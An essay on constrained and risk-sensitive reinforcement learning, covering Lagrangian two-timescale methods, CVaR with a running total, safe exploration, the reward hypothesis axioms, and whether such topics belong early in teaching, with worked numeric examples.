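In practice, a deterministic policy may often do nearly as well. With one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, which matters little if the process rarely visits that state. But the designer can't count on this without solving the constrained problem. More generally, Skalse and Abate find in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward of the standard kind can't express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks.

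### A price that moves faster than the policy

Szepesvári's solution in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* is to keep changing the price while the policy learns. Each round has three parts:

1. Estimate the current policy's expected total under every reward function.
2. Raise the price λ_i if the policy falls short of limit i. Lower it, though never below zero, if the policy has room to spare.
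3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that improves its total under r₀ + Σλ_i r_i.

In this two-timescale algorithm, the step sizes for the policy and the Lagrange multiplier both shrink over time, but the policy's have to shrink faster. For example, the policy could take steps of size 1/k in round k and the multiplier steps of size 1/k^0.75. By round 10,000, the multiplier's steps are ten times as large as the policy's.

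The Lagrange multiplier is meant to almost finish adjusting before the policy moves much. Szepesvári motivates this with a theorem by John Danskin. Suppose that for every policy, the multiplier takes the value that is worst for the planner. Under certain conditions, the slope of this worst case with respect to the policy is the same as if the multiplier were fixed at that value. A small step that improves the merged reward at the current multiplier is then also a step towards solving the constrained problem.

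Szepesvári admits that the theorem's conditions don't hold here. For instance, if a policy violates the constraint, the worst-case Lagrange multiplier is infinite. He also says he hasn't seen a complete analysis of the method, and he lists a proof that it works among his open questions.

His evidence is a simulation with one state and two actions. Let x be the probability of the first action, which costs 1, while the other costs nothing. The limit requires x to be at least ½, so the best choice is x = ½. The merged cost is

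x + λ(½ − x),

and the optimal price is 1. When Szepesvári gives the price steps of 1/√k and the policy steps of 1/k, x swings back and forth but settles at ½. When he swaps the step sizes, the price settles and x keeps swinging between 0 and 1.

The policy swings between extremes because nothing makes it stop halfway, however close the Lagrange multiplier gets to 1. The multiplier changes slowly, so while it is just below 1, the policy has time to move all the way to x = 0, which breaks the limit. The multiplier then rises above 1, and the policy moves all the way to x = 1.

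Szepesvári complains that nearly all published two-timescale methods for constrained MDPs use the version that fails, which updates the Lagrange multiplier more slowly than the policy. They include a 2005 method by Borkar, who pioneered both two-timescale algorithms and the Lagrangian approach to learning in constrained MDPs. Szepesvári thinks researchers choose this version because it is simpler to analyze and lets them use any existing MDP algorithm for the policy. Updating the policy more slowly instead would require an algorithm that changes it gradually.

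Szepesvári's complaint is convincing if the user keeps the final policy. It matters less if the user averages over the rounds, a common remedy he mentions, because the swings between 0 and 1 can average out to about ½. In an MDP with several states, averaging the action probabilities directly can give different totals, so the user should average the occupancy measures and derive a stationary policy from the result.

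Another remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for violating the limit, so the effective multiplier responds immediately to the current policy. Suppose λ is 1 in the simulation. The effective multiplier is then above 1 when x is below ½, which pushes x up, and below 1 when x is above ½, which lets x fall. The policies are no longer tied, so x can settle only at ½.

Instability is a problem in larger systems too. The DeepMind team wanted robots to minimize their energy use while keeping their success rate above a limit, and found that the Lagrangian method could be highly unstable. They rescaled the multipliers and trained a neural network to predict them for each starting state. They also gave the network the limits as inputs so that one system could handle many limits, which reduced the swings. Even in his own simulation, Szepesvári finds the swings and slow convergence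 worrying.

### Keeping to the limit while learning

An algorithm can break the limit many times before it settles on a safe policy. In his notes, Szepesvári discusses several papers on methods meant to control these violations during learning.

Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta studied learners that don't know the transition probabilities. Their algorithms use optimism in the face of uncertainty, and the bounds on lost reward and total constraint violation grow roughly with the square root of the learning time. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing. The total matters more than the average if every violation injures someone.

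Liyuan Zheng and Lillian Ratliff proved a stronger result: with high probability, their algorithm's policies meet the constraints at every step. But their algorithm starts with the transition probabilities and a safe policy. Bertsekas's constrained rollout needs a similar starting policy. Szepesvári also mentions a 2017 method by Joshua Achiam and colleagues that aims to keep the constraints satisfied during learning. He describes this as a harder problem than the one the DeepMind team addressed. He lists efficient exploration under constraints as another open question.

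### Why simpler problems come first

Szepesvári says that constrained MDPs are "genuinely different" from ordinary ones and that combining the rewards isn't enough to solve them. The reward hypothesis therefore seems limiting to him, except for problems without such constraints. But he also reads it as advice to concentrate research on problems with one objective, because the field will progress fastest that way. He thinks the two-timescale algorithm supports that advice.

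The argument is strong because much of the algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning. Estimating how far a policy is from a constraint's limit is the same task as estimating its reward. Improving the policy with the Lagrange multiplier held at its current value is a step on a single-reward problem. Better methods for either task therefore help with constrained problems too, even if they were designed for unconstrained ones.

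Szepesvári's 2010 book already contains most of what is needed to handle constraints. In its actor-critic methods, one component estimates values while another improves the policy more slowly. A reader who knew these methods could handle a constraint by adding one more value estimate and a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily the constraint is weighted.

He had reasoned similarly in his 2019 talk *Curiosity, unobserved rewards and neural networks in RL*, whose slides model curiosity in a simplified world where the learner can observe every state. He wrote, "You have to start somewhere," and hoped that some of the ideas would carry over to the general case.

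In the 2020 post, he turns this into a principle that researchers should prioritize understanding simpler problems thoroughly over working on more complex ones. He wants them to apply it in moderation and says good research is always at the edge of what is possible. The principle includes no criterion for when a simple problem is understood well enough to move on, so two researchers could accept it and still disagree about whether to work on constraints now.

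This reuse works for methods that change a policy gradually, but Q-learning and value iteration normally lead to a policy that takes the best action in each state. When a loop adjusts the penalty for risk, such a policy can keep switching between too risky and too cautious. Sutton and Barto spend most of their core chapters on methods that choose actions by their estimated values, and don't reach policy gradient methods until chapter 13. A student could therefore understand the simpler problem well but have learned the wrong methods for the constrained one.

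The principle that simpler problems come first supports teaching the ordinary MDP first, but it doesn't justify leaving constraints out of a textbook. The two-state example needs little more than the definitions of a policy and expected reward, and would fit on a page near the end of an opening chapter. Szepesvári made his compromises in the 2010 book for brevity, so its omission of constraints isn't evidence that he was already applying the principle.

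He returned to the comparison in October 2022 with a talk titled *Are Multicriteria MDPs Harder to Solve Than Single-Criteria MDPs?* at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. Four years later, *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) described the foundations of MDPs with several objectives as incomplete.

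## The case for teaching constraints and risk early

Many practical tasks come with constraints, but Szepesvári's advice to study simpler problems first treats them as a complication to add later. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tax collection system that New York State's tax department deployed, with legal, business and resource constraints. The department presumably did not want to trade compliance with the law for extra revenue. A student who has only seen problems with a single reward would have to change the department's problem before starting to solve it.

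Another reason to teach these topics early is that an average can hide rare but very bad outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may prefer a slower route to one where an overturned lorry occasionally causes a huge delay. Suppose the highway takes 30 minutes on 98% of days and three hours on the other 2%, for an average of 33 minutes, while the back roads always take 40. A learner that minimises average travel time will take the highway every day and be hours late about once in ten working weeks.

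A penalty can change that, but only at current travel times. If each late arrival counts as an extra 400 minutes, the highway's average rises to 41 minutes and the learner switches to the back roads. If roadworks then slow the back roads to 50 minutes, the learner goes back to taking the highway every day. With a 1% limit on late arrivals, it could take the highway on at most half of days, however slow the back roads became. A student who has only met penalties may think any limit can be exceeded when the alternative is bad enough.

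### Changing the objective or the exploration

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the learner's objective and those that change how it gathers experience.

The first family includes worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives. García and Fernández illustrate the worst-case objective with an example by Matthias Heger. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximizes expected return picks the first policy, risking a loss of 266 points to gain one on average. A learner that maximizes the worst-case return picks the second.

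Heger also proposed a worst-case version of Q-learning:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max_{a′} Q̂(s′, a′) ).

An estimate can fall but never rise, so a single rare bad outcome permanently lowers an action's estimate. Gaskett tested the algorithm on a cliff-walking problem with random transitions and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

A learner can still cause harm during training even if its objective accounts for risk. Geibel and Wysotzki's method subtracts from the objective a multiple of the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash. But García and Fernández point out that the learner has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate that probability. They also object that constrained objectives don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term and depend on someone choosing the right threshold.

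The second family deals with this by giving the learner outside knowledge or a measure of risk to guide its exploration. The knowledge can be a good starting policy, a set of demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during learning. The winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition started from neural networks that copied error-free teachers. García and Fernández warn that a good start isn't enough, because the learner can still end up in dangerous situations when it explores further.

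This division would help a beginner, though some methods belong to both families. For example, the survey puts Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel's rule for safe exploration in the constrained objectives family, although the rule is meant to control how the learner explores.

### CVaR with a running total

CVaR shows how much new theory a course on risk would need. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* (2023) explains that dynamic programming can't optimise CVaR directly. One solution is to add the total reward so far to the state.

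Suppose a game has two rounds. The first gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the second, the player either takes a sure 4 or gambles on an even chance of 0 or 12. The second round doesn't depend on the first, so in an ordinary MDP the player would have no reason to remember the first result. Here, the player wants the highest average total reward over the worst half of games.

| Second-round policy | Equally likely totals | Mean | CVaR (worst half) |
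|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 4 | 4, 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Always gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 | 11 | 5 |
| Gamble only after winning 10 | 4, 4, 10, 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Gamble only after winning 0 | 0, 12, 14, 14 | 10 | 6 |

The best policy depends on the first result. Without that information, the player can't do better than 5, even by randomising.

A planner can find the best policy without listing them all by using another formula for CVaR. For the worst fraction α of cases,

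CVaR_α(G) = max_b { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] },

where G is the total and b is a target. The expectation is the average shortfall below the target. For a fixed b, the planner only has to minimise that average, which is an ordinary dynamic programming problem once the running total is part of the state.

With a target of b = 12, a player who won 0 in the first round falls short by 8 after taking the 4, or by an average of 6 after gambling, so gambling is better. A player who won 10 has no shortfall after taking the 4 but an average shortfall of 1 after gambling, so taking the 4 is better. With the better choice in each case, the average shortfall is 3, so this target gives 12 − 2 × 3 = 6. The planner repeats this for other targets and keeps the best. A target of 4 gives 4, a target of 10 gives 5, and a target of 20 gives 1.

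A student who has followed Bertsekas's truck already knows the main step, because the running total does the same job as the fuel gauge. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total "stock" and credit its use for CVaR to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. When later rewards are discounted, the stock c changes by the rule

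c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/γ,

where dividing by γ keeps past earnings on the same scale as the next reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues also used stock to train one agent that could aim for a range of different scores in the video game Pong.

In the example, the player who maximises CVaR gambles when behind, which most people wouldn't expect from an objective meant to avoid risk. Animals can behave similarly. Bellemare (2023), in a lecture titled *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, described a 1980 experiment in which well-fed birds preferred a guaranteed amount of food to a gamble and hungry birds preferred the gamble. Gambling makes sense for a bird that will starve without a lucky find, but a hospital might not want a treatment program to take more chances with a patient who is already doing badly.

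The player's preferences also change partway through the game. After winning 0, a player who recalculated CVaR for the second round alone would abandon the original plan to gamble and take the sure 4, because the worst half of the gamble pays nothing. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) calls this problem time inconsistency. The planner has to decide at the start which total to optimize and stick to it.

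The extra state makes larger problems harder. If rewards can take any value, so can the running total, and the planner has to round it. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* reports that researchers consider such methods inefficient in practice. Prashanth and Fu instead change the policy gradually and use a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit on risk. They update the multiplier more slowly than the policy, the order Szepesvári had criticised two years earlier.

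### Explore only where return is likely

Most exploration algorithms assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if, for example, a helicopter crashes and can't fly back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore requires the learner to keep a good chance of returning to its starting state.

The learner has a belief about the transition probabilities, follows an exploration policy π_o from its home state s₀, and may be recalled at a random time T. The policy is δ-safe if some return policy π_r satisfies

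P(reach s₀ by following π_o until T and then π_r) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how the world works. A designer who sets δ = 0.98 accepts at most a 2% chance that the learner can't get home when recalled.

Moldovan and Abbeel explain why simpler rules, such as a list of safe actions, don't work. Safety also depends on how often the learner takes each action. An action that wrecks a robot 1% of the time is 99% safe if the robot takes it once, but only about 37% safe if it takes it a hundred times.

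Another simple rule, requiring a way home in every world the learner considers possible, is too weak, because the return policy has to work even when the learner doesn't know which of those worlds it is in. Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two passages leads home and that the other is a trap. There is a way home in both possible worlds, but the robot doesn't know which passage to take.

Averaging the possible worlds into one model also fails. Suppose a door either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has a 50% chance of working, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get out eventually, when in fact it has a 50% chance of being trapped forever.

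Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It replaces the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and calculates a correction for the uncertainty.
2. It solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy. This gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state.
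3. It solves a constrained MDP that maximises a bonus for exploring, while keeping a lower bound on the overall chance of return at or above δ.
4. It takes one action, updates its belief and starts again.

The third step is perhaps the best argument for teaching constraints early. A student who had read only Sutton and Barto's core chapters could follow the second step but wouldn't have seen the kind of problem in the third. Moldovan and Abbeel refer readers to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, for ways to solve it. The algorithm works with most existing exploration methods because it uses only their exploration bonuses, so a teacher could add it to a lecture on optimism without replacing existing material.

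The condition is stricter than necessary, so the learner can be too cautious. In one simulated grid, a robot can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Going east would leave it stranded if an unseen square had one particular height out of five, so its true chance of return is 0.8. The algorithm overestimates the chance of failure as 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the robot goes east only if δ is 0.6 or less.

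Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They used entropy to measure how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No safety rule | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. The others had longer to explore because they couldn't get stuck so easily, although safety and exploration are often in tension. The results come from one area of Mars, so they're weak evidence about which safety level is best.

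The rule permits harmful actions if the learner can still get home afterwards. In Sutton and Barto's cliff walking example, the learner returns to the start after every fall, so every policy is δ-safe, even one that repeatedly walks off the cliff. A household robot could likewise knock someone over and still return to its charger. Moldovan and Abbeel say their framework can also limit the chance of leaving a predefined safe set, but somebody has to define that set. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later algorithm that avoids both unsafe actions and states where the learner would get stuck.

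The learner also needs quite a lot of prior knowledge. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent must already have a function that gives the transition dynamics from the observable features of a state. The Mars rover, for example, starts with information about how steep a slope it can climb and only has to find out where the slopes are.

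### Recent books and courses

General introductions haven't adopted this order. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025) covers the field in about 200 pages, including a chapter on language models, but none of its 34 main sections has constrained MDPs, risk or safety in its title. The subsections on "policy constraint methods" and "behavior-constrained" policy gradients are about offline learning, which means learning from a fixed set of data.

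Murphy's opening chapter covers reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn reward. Distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole range of possible returns and not only their mean, has a section of about a page near the end. The section on balancing exploration against reward is about five pages long.

Mahajan's course notes, updated in March 2026, cover constrained MDPs in section 20.1 of the chapter on the *Linear programming formulation*. Like Puterman, Mahajan introduces constraints once students have the tool for solving them, so students learn about them late.

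Some specialised teaching gives risk a more prominent place. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) devotes 384 pages to the distribution of returns rather than only their mean. Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook, praised it for showing how agents can use full reward distributions to make better decisions. Even so, its chapter list places the distribution of returns in chapter 2 but control, which is about choosing actions, only in chapter 7 of 11.

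Bellemare devoted one of the three parts of his guest lecture at MIT to risk-sensitive control, but the lecture was the course's 22nd. At the University of Waterloo, Poupart (2025) introduced risk-sensitive objectives, including CVaR, in lecture 9. He defines CVaR on his slide as the average of the returns at or above a chosen percentile. That is the usual definition for costs, so a student who applied it to rewards would average the best outcomes instead of the worst.

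Prashanth and Fu's monograph comes closest to the order that advocates of early teaching would want. It covers MDPs in 14 pages and measures of risk in the next 10, before it introduces temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Sarsa and Q-learning.

### What an early chapter would displace

The main objection is that a first course is already full. A week on constraints would mean a week less on value estimation, exploration or neural networks, which students also need for constrained problems. Prashanth and Fu's monograph supports both this objection and the case for teaching risk early. After defining the risk measures, they spend another 25 pages on policy evaluation and gradient estimation before introducing their algorithms. A student can understand a limit on risk before learning these methods, but can't do much to satisfy it without them.

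Some risk problems are also unsuitable for beginners. In a discounted MDP, finding the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard even when the planner knows every transition probability. The variance has its own Bellman equation, but Prashanth and Fu explain that policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, may not reach the best one. A teacher who started with this problem would have to explain that limitation to students who had not yet learned why policy iteration normally works.

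This is a good reason to delay algorithms for variance and CVaR, but a much weaker one to delay limits on expected totals, since a planner with a model can solve problems with those limits exactly by linear programming. In an hour, a teacher could define a constrained MDP, solve the factory's machine problem and show that the best policy may need to randomise. The two-round game would take perhaps another half hour. Safe exploration could wait until students know how ordinary exploration works, but a teacher could explain on the first day that some mistakes are permanent.

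Researchers who argue for including risk and constraints also leave a lot out. Prashanth and Fu decline to say which measure of risk is best, and they set aside robust optimisation and methods based on value functions. Their algorithm collects data with its current policy while the Lagrange multiplier is still adjusting, so the policy can exceed the risk limit during learning. Moldovan and Abbeel address safety during learning but let the designer choose δ. An engineer might choose it for a rover based on the cost of a replacement, but it's much harder to say what chance of permanent harm to a person would be acceptable.

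## Whether a single reward can express a constraint

If a single reward can express any constraint, students lose little when a course leaves constraints out, because they can write the constraint into the reward and use the methods they already know. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis supports the idea that one reward is enough. Puterman's linear programs, whose solutions sometimes have to randomise, and Szepesvári's two-state example are evidence against it. Proofs published since 2021 settle most of the mathematics. No fixed reward can express a constraint on an average, but a reward can express many constraints that apply to every run if the designer knows enough about the environment.

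### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Murphy writes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) define a goal as a ranking of lotteries. A lottery gives a probability to each possible history, which is a record of everything the agent observes and does. They prove that some reward reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. In these axioms, A, B and C are lotteries and p is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except in the fourth axiom, where p can also be 0 or 1.

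1. Completeness: for any A and B, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some p the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.
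5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four are the standard axioms of utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. The fifth lets the designer build up that utility one step at a time:

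u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where t · h is the history h with step t added at the front. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can differ from step to step.

A ranking that satisfies only the first four axioms can still be expressed by a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole history. Adding history to the state can therefore fix a violation of the fifth axiom, but not a violation of independence or continuity. If either of those is violated, there is no utility function whose expected values match the ranking, even if the agent remembers its whole history.

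### The factory breaks independence

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity. The factory owner's preferences violate both. The owner prefers always running the machine slow to always running it fast because of the limit of 0.10 breakdowns a period.

The owner can also mix each option with slow running, giving the option a weight of one third and slow running two thirds. Mixing slow with slow is still slow running, which earns 6. Mixing fast with slow earns 7.33 and produces exactly 0.10 breakdowns a period. The owner prefers the mixture of fast and slow, although the independence axiom requires her to prefer slow running alone.

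The expected utility of the mixture is ⅓u(fast) + ⅔u(slow). If u(slow) is higher than u(fast), this sum is lower than u(slow), so no reward can rank slow running above fast running and the mixture above both.

Continuity fails here. The owner ranks the mixture first, slow running second and fast running third, so continuity requires some blend of the mixture and fast running to be exactly as good as slow running. But the mixture already uses the whole allowance, so adding any fast running breaks the limit and makes the blend worse than slow running. Adding none leaves the mixture itself, which is better than slow running. Bowling and colleagues' example of this failure contains a small mistake, because the history they call infeasible meets the limit in their table. Replacing it with a history that breaks the limit fixes the example.

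Operations researchers knew of the conflict decades earlier. In *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a review for the *Journal of Optimization Theory and Applications*, White (1988) pointed out that a planner with a utility function never needs to randomise, while some of Kallenberg's constrained problems have only randomised solutions. White called this a "quite vital issue" but only noted it.

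The answer also depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, because training rarely reaches the exact optimum and usually produces a suboptimal policy. They prove that a reward can replace several objectives under this definition only if the designer's ranking of policies matches the ranking given by a weighted sum of those objectives. A single reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising one total subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

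A looser standard requires only that the right policy be optimal. Any stationary deterministic policy meets it, since the designer can reward the actions that policy takes, but this helps little if the designer doesn't already know the policy. The factory's mixture doesn't clearly meet even this standard, because any reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes "always fast" and "always slow" optimal, as Szepesvári found with his fixed multiplier.

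### Choices that depend on each other

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found a different weakness. They considered only rewards that depend on the current step and policies that never randomise, so their study does not cover the factory's mixture. In one type of task, the designer names a set of acceptable policies, and a reward succeeds if those policies are optimal and all others are worse.

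In an example with two states and two actions, a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The designer accepts only the two policies that press different buttons in the two rooms. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each room. Pressing button 1 in both rooms is therefore also optimal, though the designer wanted to rule it out.

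Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, so adding memory to the state can help. If the state includes the last button pressed, the designer can reward the robot for pressing the other one. With constraints on totals, the right action in one state also depends on what the agent does elsewhere, but adding memory doesn't always solve the problem.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the lack of a suitable reward for some tasks as a limit on using rewards to write down goals.

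One of their experiments gives the reward hypothesis more support. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The researchers designated two very cautious policies as acceptable, and their algorithm found a reward for them. With that reward, Q-learning soon learned one of the two, while the conventional reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. So a reward can produce caution near a hazard, at least when the designer can describe the cautious policies in advance.

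### A reward that changes during learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can still solve constrained problems if the reward can change. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, a class that includes constrained MDPs. The paper first proves that a fixed reward can't capture all such goals, because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy and some of these goals have no deterministic optimal policy.

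They then treat the problem as a game, as Szepesvári did. In each round, a "cost player" sets the reward and a "policy player" uses a standard algorithm to do well under it. The average of the occupancy measures converges to a solution, and with suitable algorithms the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

In a simple version for the factory, the cost player starts with a penalty of 25 for each breakdown. After each round, it changes the penalty by 100 times the difference between that round's expected breakdown rate and 0.10.

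| Round | Charge per breakdown | Value of fast | Value of slow | Choice | Next charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5.00 | 4.75 | Fast | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 3.00 | 4.25 | Slow | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 4.00 | 4.50 | Slow | 25 |

The cycle then repeats, so the machine runs fast in one round out of three, the best it can do within the limit. A fast round raises the charge by 10 and a slow round lowers it by 5, so only this proportion keeps the charge steady.

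*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this line of work to problems with too many states to list in a table, and includes safety limits as penalties.

Zahavy and colleagues' result allows existing algorithms to be reused, but it doesn't answer the objection to the reward hypothesis, because the designer still has to state the limit separately and the cost player has to keep comparing the agent's behaviour with it. Their guarantee also covers only the average over rounds, so individual rounds can exceed the limit, as every fast round does here.

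### The owner's price

A defender of the reward hypothesis can argue that the problem is the owner's stated limit, not the reward. The owner would surely accept a rate of 0.1001 in return for a fortune. If so, she has some price for a breakdown, and the limit is a rough substitute for a price she hasn't worked out. Whatever that price is, she has no reason to prefer the mixture to the better of the two speeds.

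Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence with a coin toss. In the factory's case, suppose the coin has a two-thirds chance of heads. On heads, the machine will run slow whatever the owner chooses, and on tails, it will run at the speed she has chosen. The coin has already landed, but nobody has looked at it. Her choice matters only if it landed tails, and in that case she prefers slow to fast, so she should choose slow.

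This is convincing for a single decision. A surgeon can't make an unacceptably dangerous operation acceptable by tossing a coin to decide whether to perform it. It seems less convincing for a fleet of 300 machines, where running 100 fast and 200 slow causes an average of 30 breakdowns per period. If the repair crews can handle 30, running 200 machines slowly leaves crews free to repair the fast ones.

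But utility theory can also allow the owner to prefer a mixed fleet. If the limit exists because of the crews, the thirty-first breakdown costs much more than the first, so her utility depends on the total number of breakdowns and her preference violates no axiom. Many limits on averages are probably stand-ins for rising costs of this kind, and a designer who knows those costs should use them instead of a limit.

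The reply fails when the designer has no authority to set the trade-off between reward and violations of the constraint. New York's tax department, for example, couldn't decide for itself how much extra revenue would justify breaking the law. The trade-off can also be hard to work out. White observed that utility functions are difficult to determine in practice and that decision makers may not accept the idea of utility at all.

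A limit and a price also lead to different choices when circumstances change, as with the commuter's choice of route. If fast running became profitable enough, an owner who really put a price on breakdowns should accept more of them, but an owner who meant the limit would still want the rate to stay at or below 0.10.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps the limit on expected future cost but applies it after every history that can occur, whereas an ordinary constrained MDP applies it only at the start. A policy therefore can't offset high costs after one history with low costs after others that didn't happen. With a discount rate of 0.9, the factory's allowance is 1 discounted breakdown. The policy that tosses two coins on the first morning fails, because after two heads its expected future cost is 2. The policy that randomises afresh each period still passes, so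 the owner still wants a mixture that no fixed reward can single out.

### What a larger state can absorb

A larger state works well when the limit concerns what has happened on the current run, as with the truck's fuel. It can also help with some limits on averages. Suppose the owner wants to limit the long-run breakdown rate on each run. The owner can count breakdowns, run the factory fast whenever the average so far is below 0.10, and run it slow otherwise. Earnings then approach 7.33 a period without randomising, though the count can grow without bound.

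Bowling and colleagues apply the same remedy to risk. In their example, an agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. An agent that dislikes variance strongly enough should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom because the agent only needs to remember its first reward.

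Memory fixes the policy in this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose a lottery's score is its mean minus four times its variance. A certain 1 scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0, while an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The agent therefore prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, even though it prefers 1 to 0.

Exponential utility is easier to express as a single reward. If the utility of a total reward R is 1 − exp(−0.1R), a reward of 10 becomes a reward of 0.632, and everything after it counts 0.368 times as much. Two such rewards in a row give 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, which equals 1 − exp(−2), the utility of a total of 20. So if no reward is negative, this aversion to risk satisfies all five axioms without adding anything to the state.

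This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that no reward reproduces exponential utility when the discount rate is at least 0.5. They keep the discount rate fixed, as most textbooks do, whereas Bowling and colleagues let it vary with each step. A negative reward would need a multiplier above 1, which Bowling and colleagues exclude but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow.

Enlarging the state can't account for a limit on an average across runs. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the runs that start on the right produce a surplus that the other runs use up. An agent that starts on the left can remember its entire history and still have no record of that surplus, because it comes from other runs.

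### A large enough penalty

A designer can enforce a hard constraint through the reward by making the penalty for violating it large enough, without having to find an exact value. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which an optimal controller also respects a safety constraint. It shows that a finite penalty for failure is always enough and that larger penalties don't make the controller worse at its task.

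It is hard to know how large the penalty must be, and Massiani and colleagues admit that the minimum is often impossible to compute. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 points and has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a forbidden state. The penalty has to exceed 10,000 to deter the agent, or 10 million if the chance is one in a million. Discounting increases the required penalty further. With a discount rate of 0.9, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later has to be about 38,000 times as large.

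An enormous penalty can slow down learning, so *ROSARL* (2023) gives a method for estimating the smallest penalty that minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state. This helps a designer who wants as little risk as possible, but not one who wants to accept risk up to a fixed limit.

Some safety rules need a different reward in every environment. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state, a rule much like Moldovan and Abbeel's. A designer with a complete map can penalise every state from which the agent can't return to the start. The same reward would be wrong on another map, and an agent that is still exploring doesn't have a complete map.

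When every way of running the machine risks a breakdown, a larger penalty can produce a policy the owner doesn't want. Suppose the factory can also switch the machine off, which earns nothing and causes no breakdowns. With a penalty below 26.67 for each breakdown, the machine always runs fast. Between 26.67 and 120 it always runs slow, and above 120 it stays off, so a designer who kept raising the penalty for safety would end up closing the factory.

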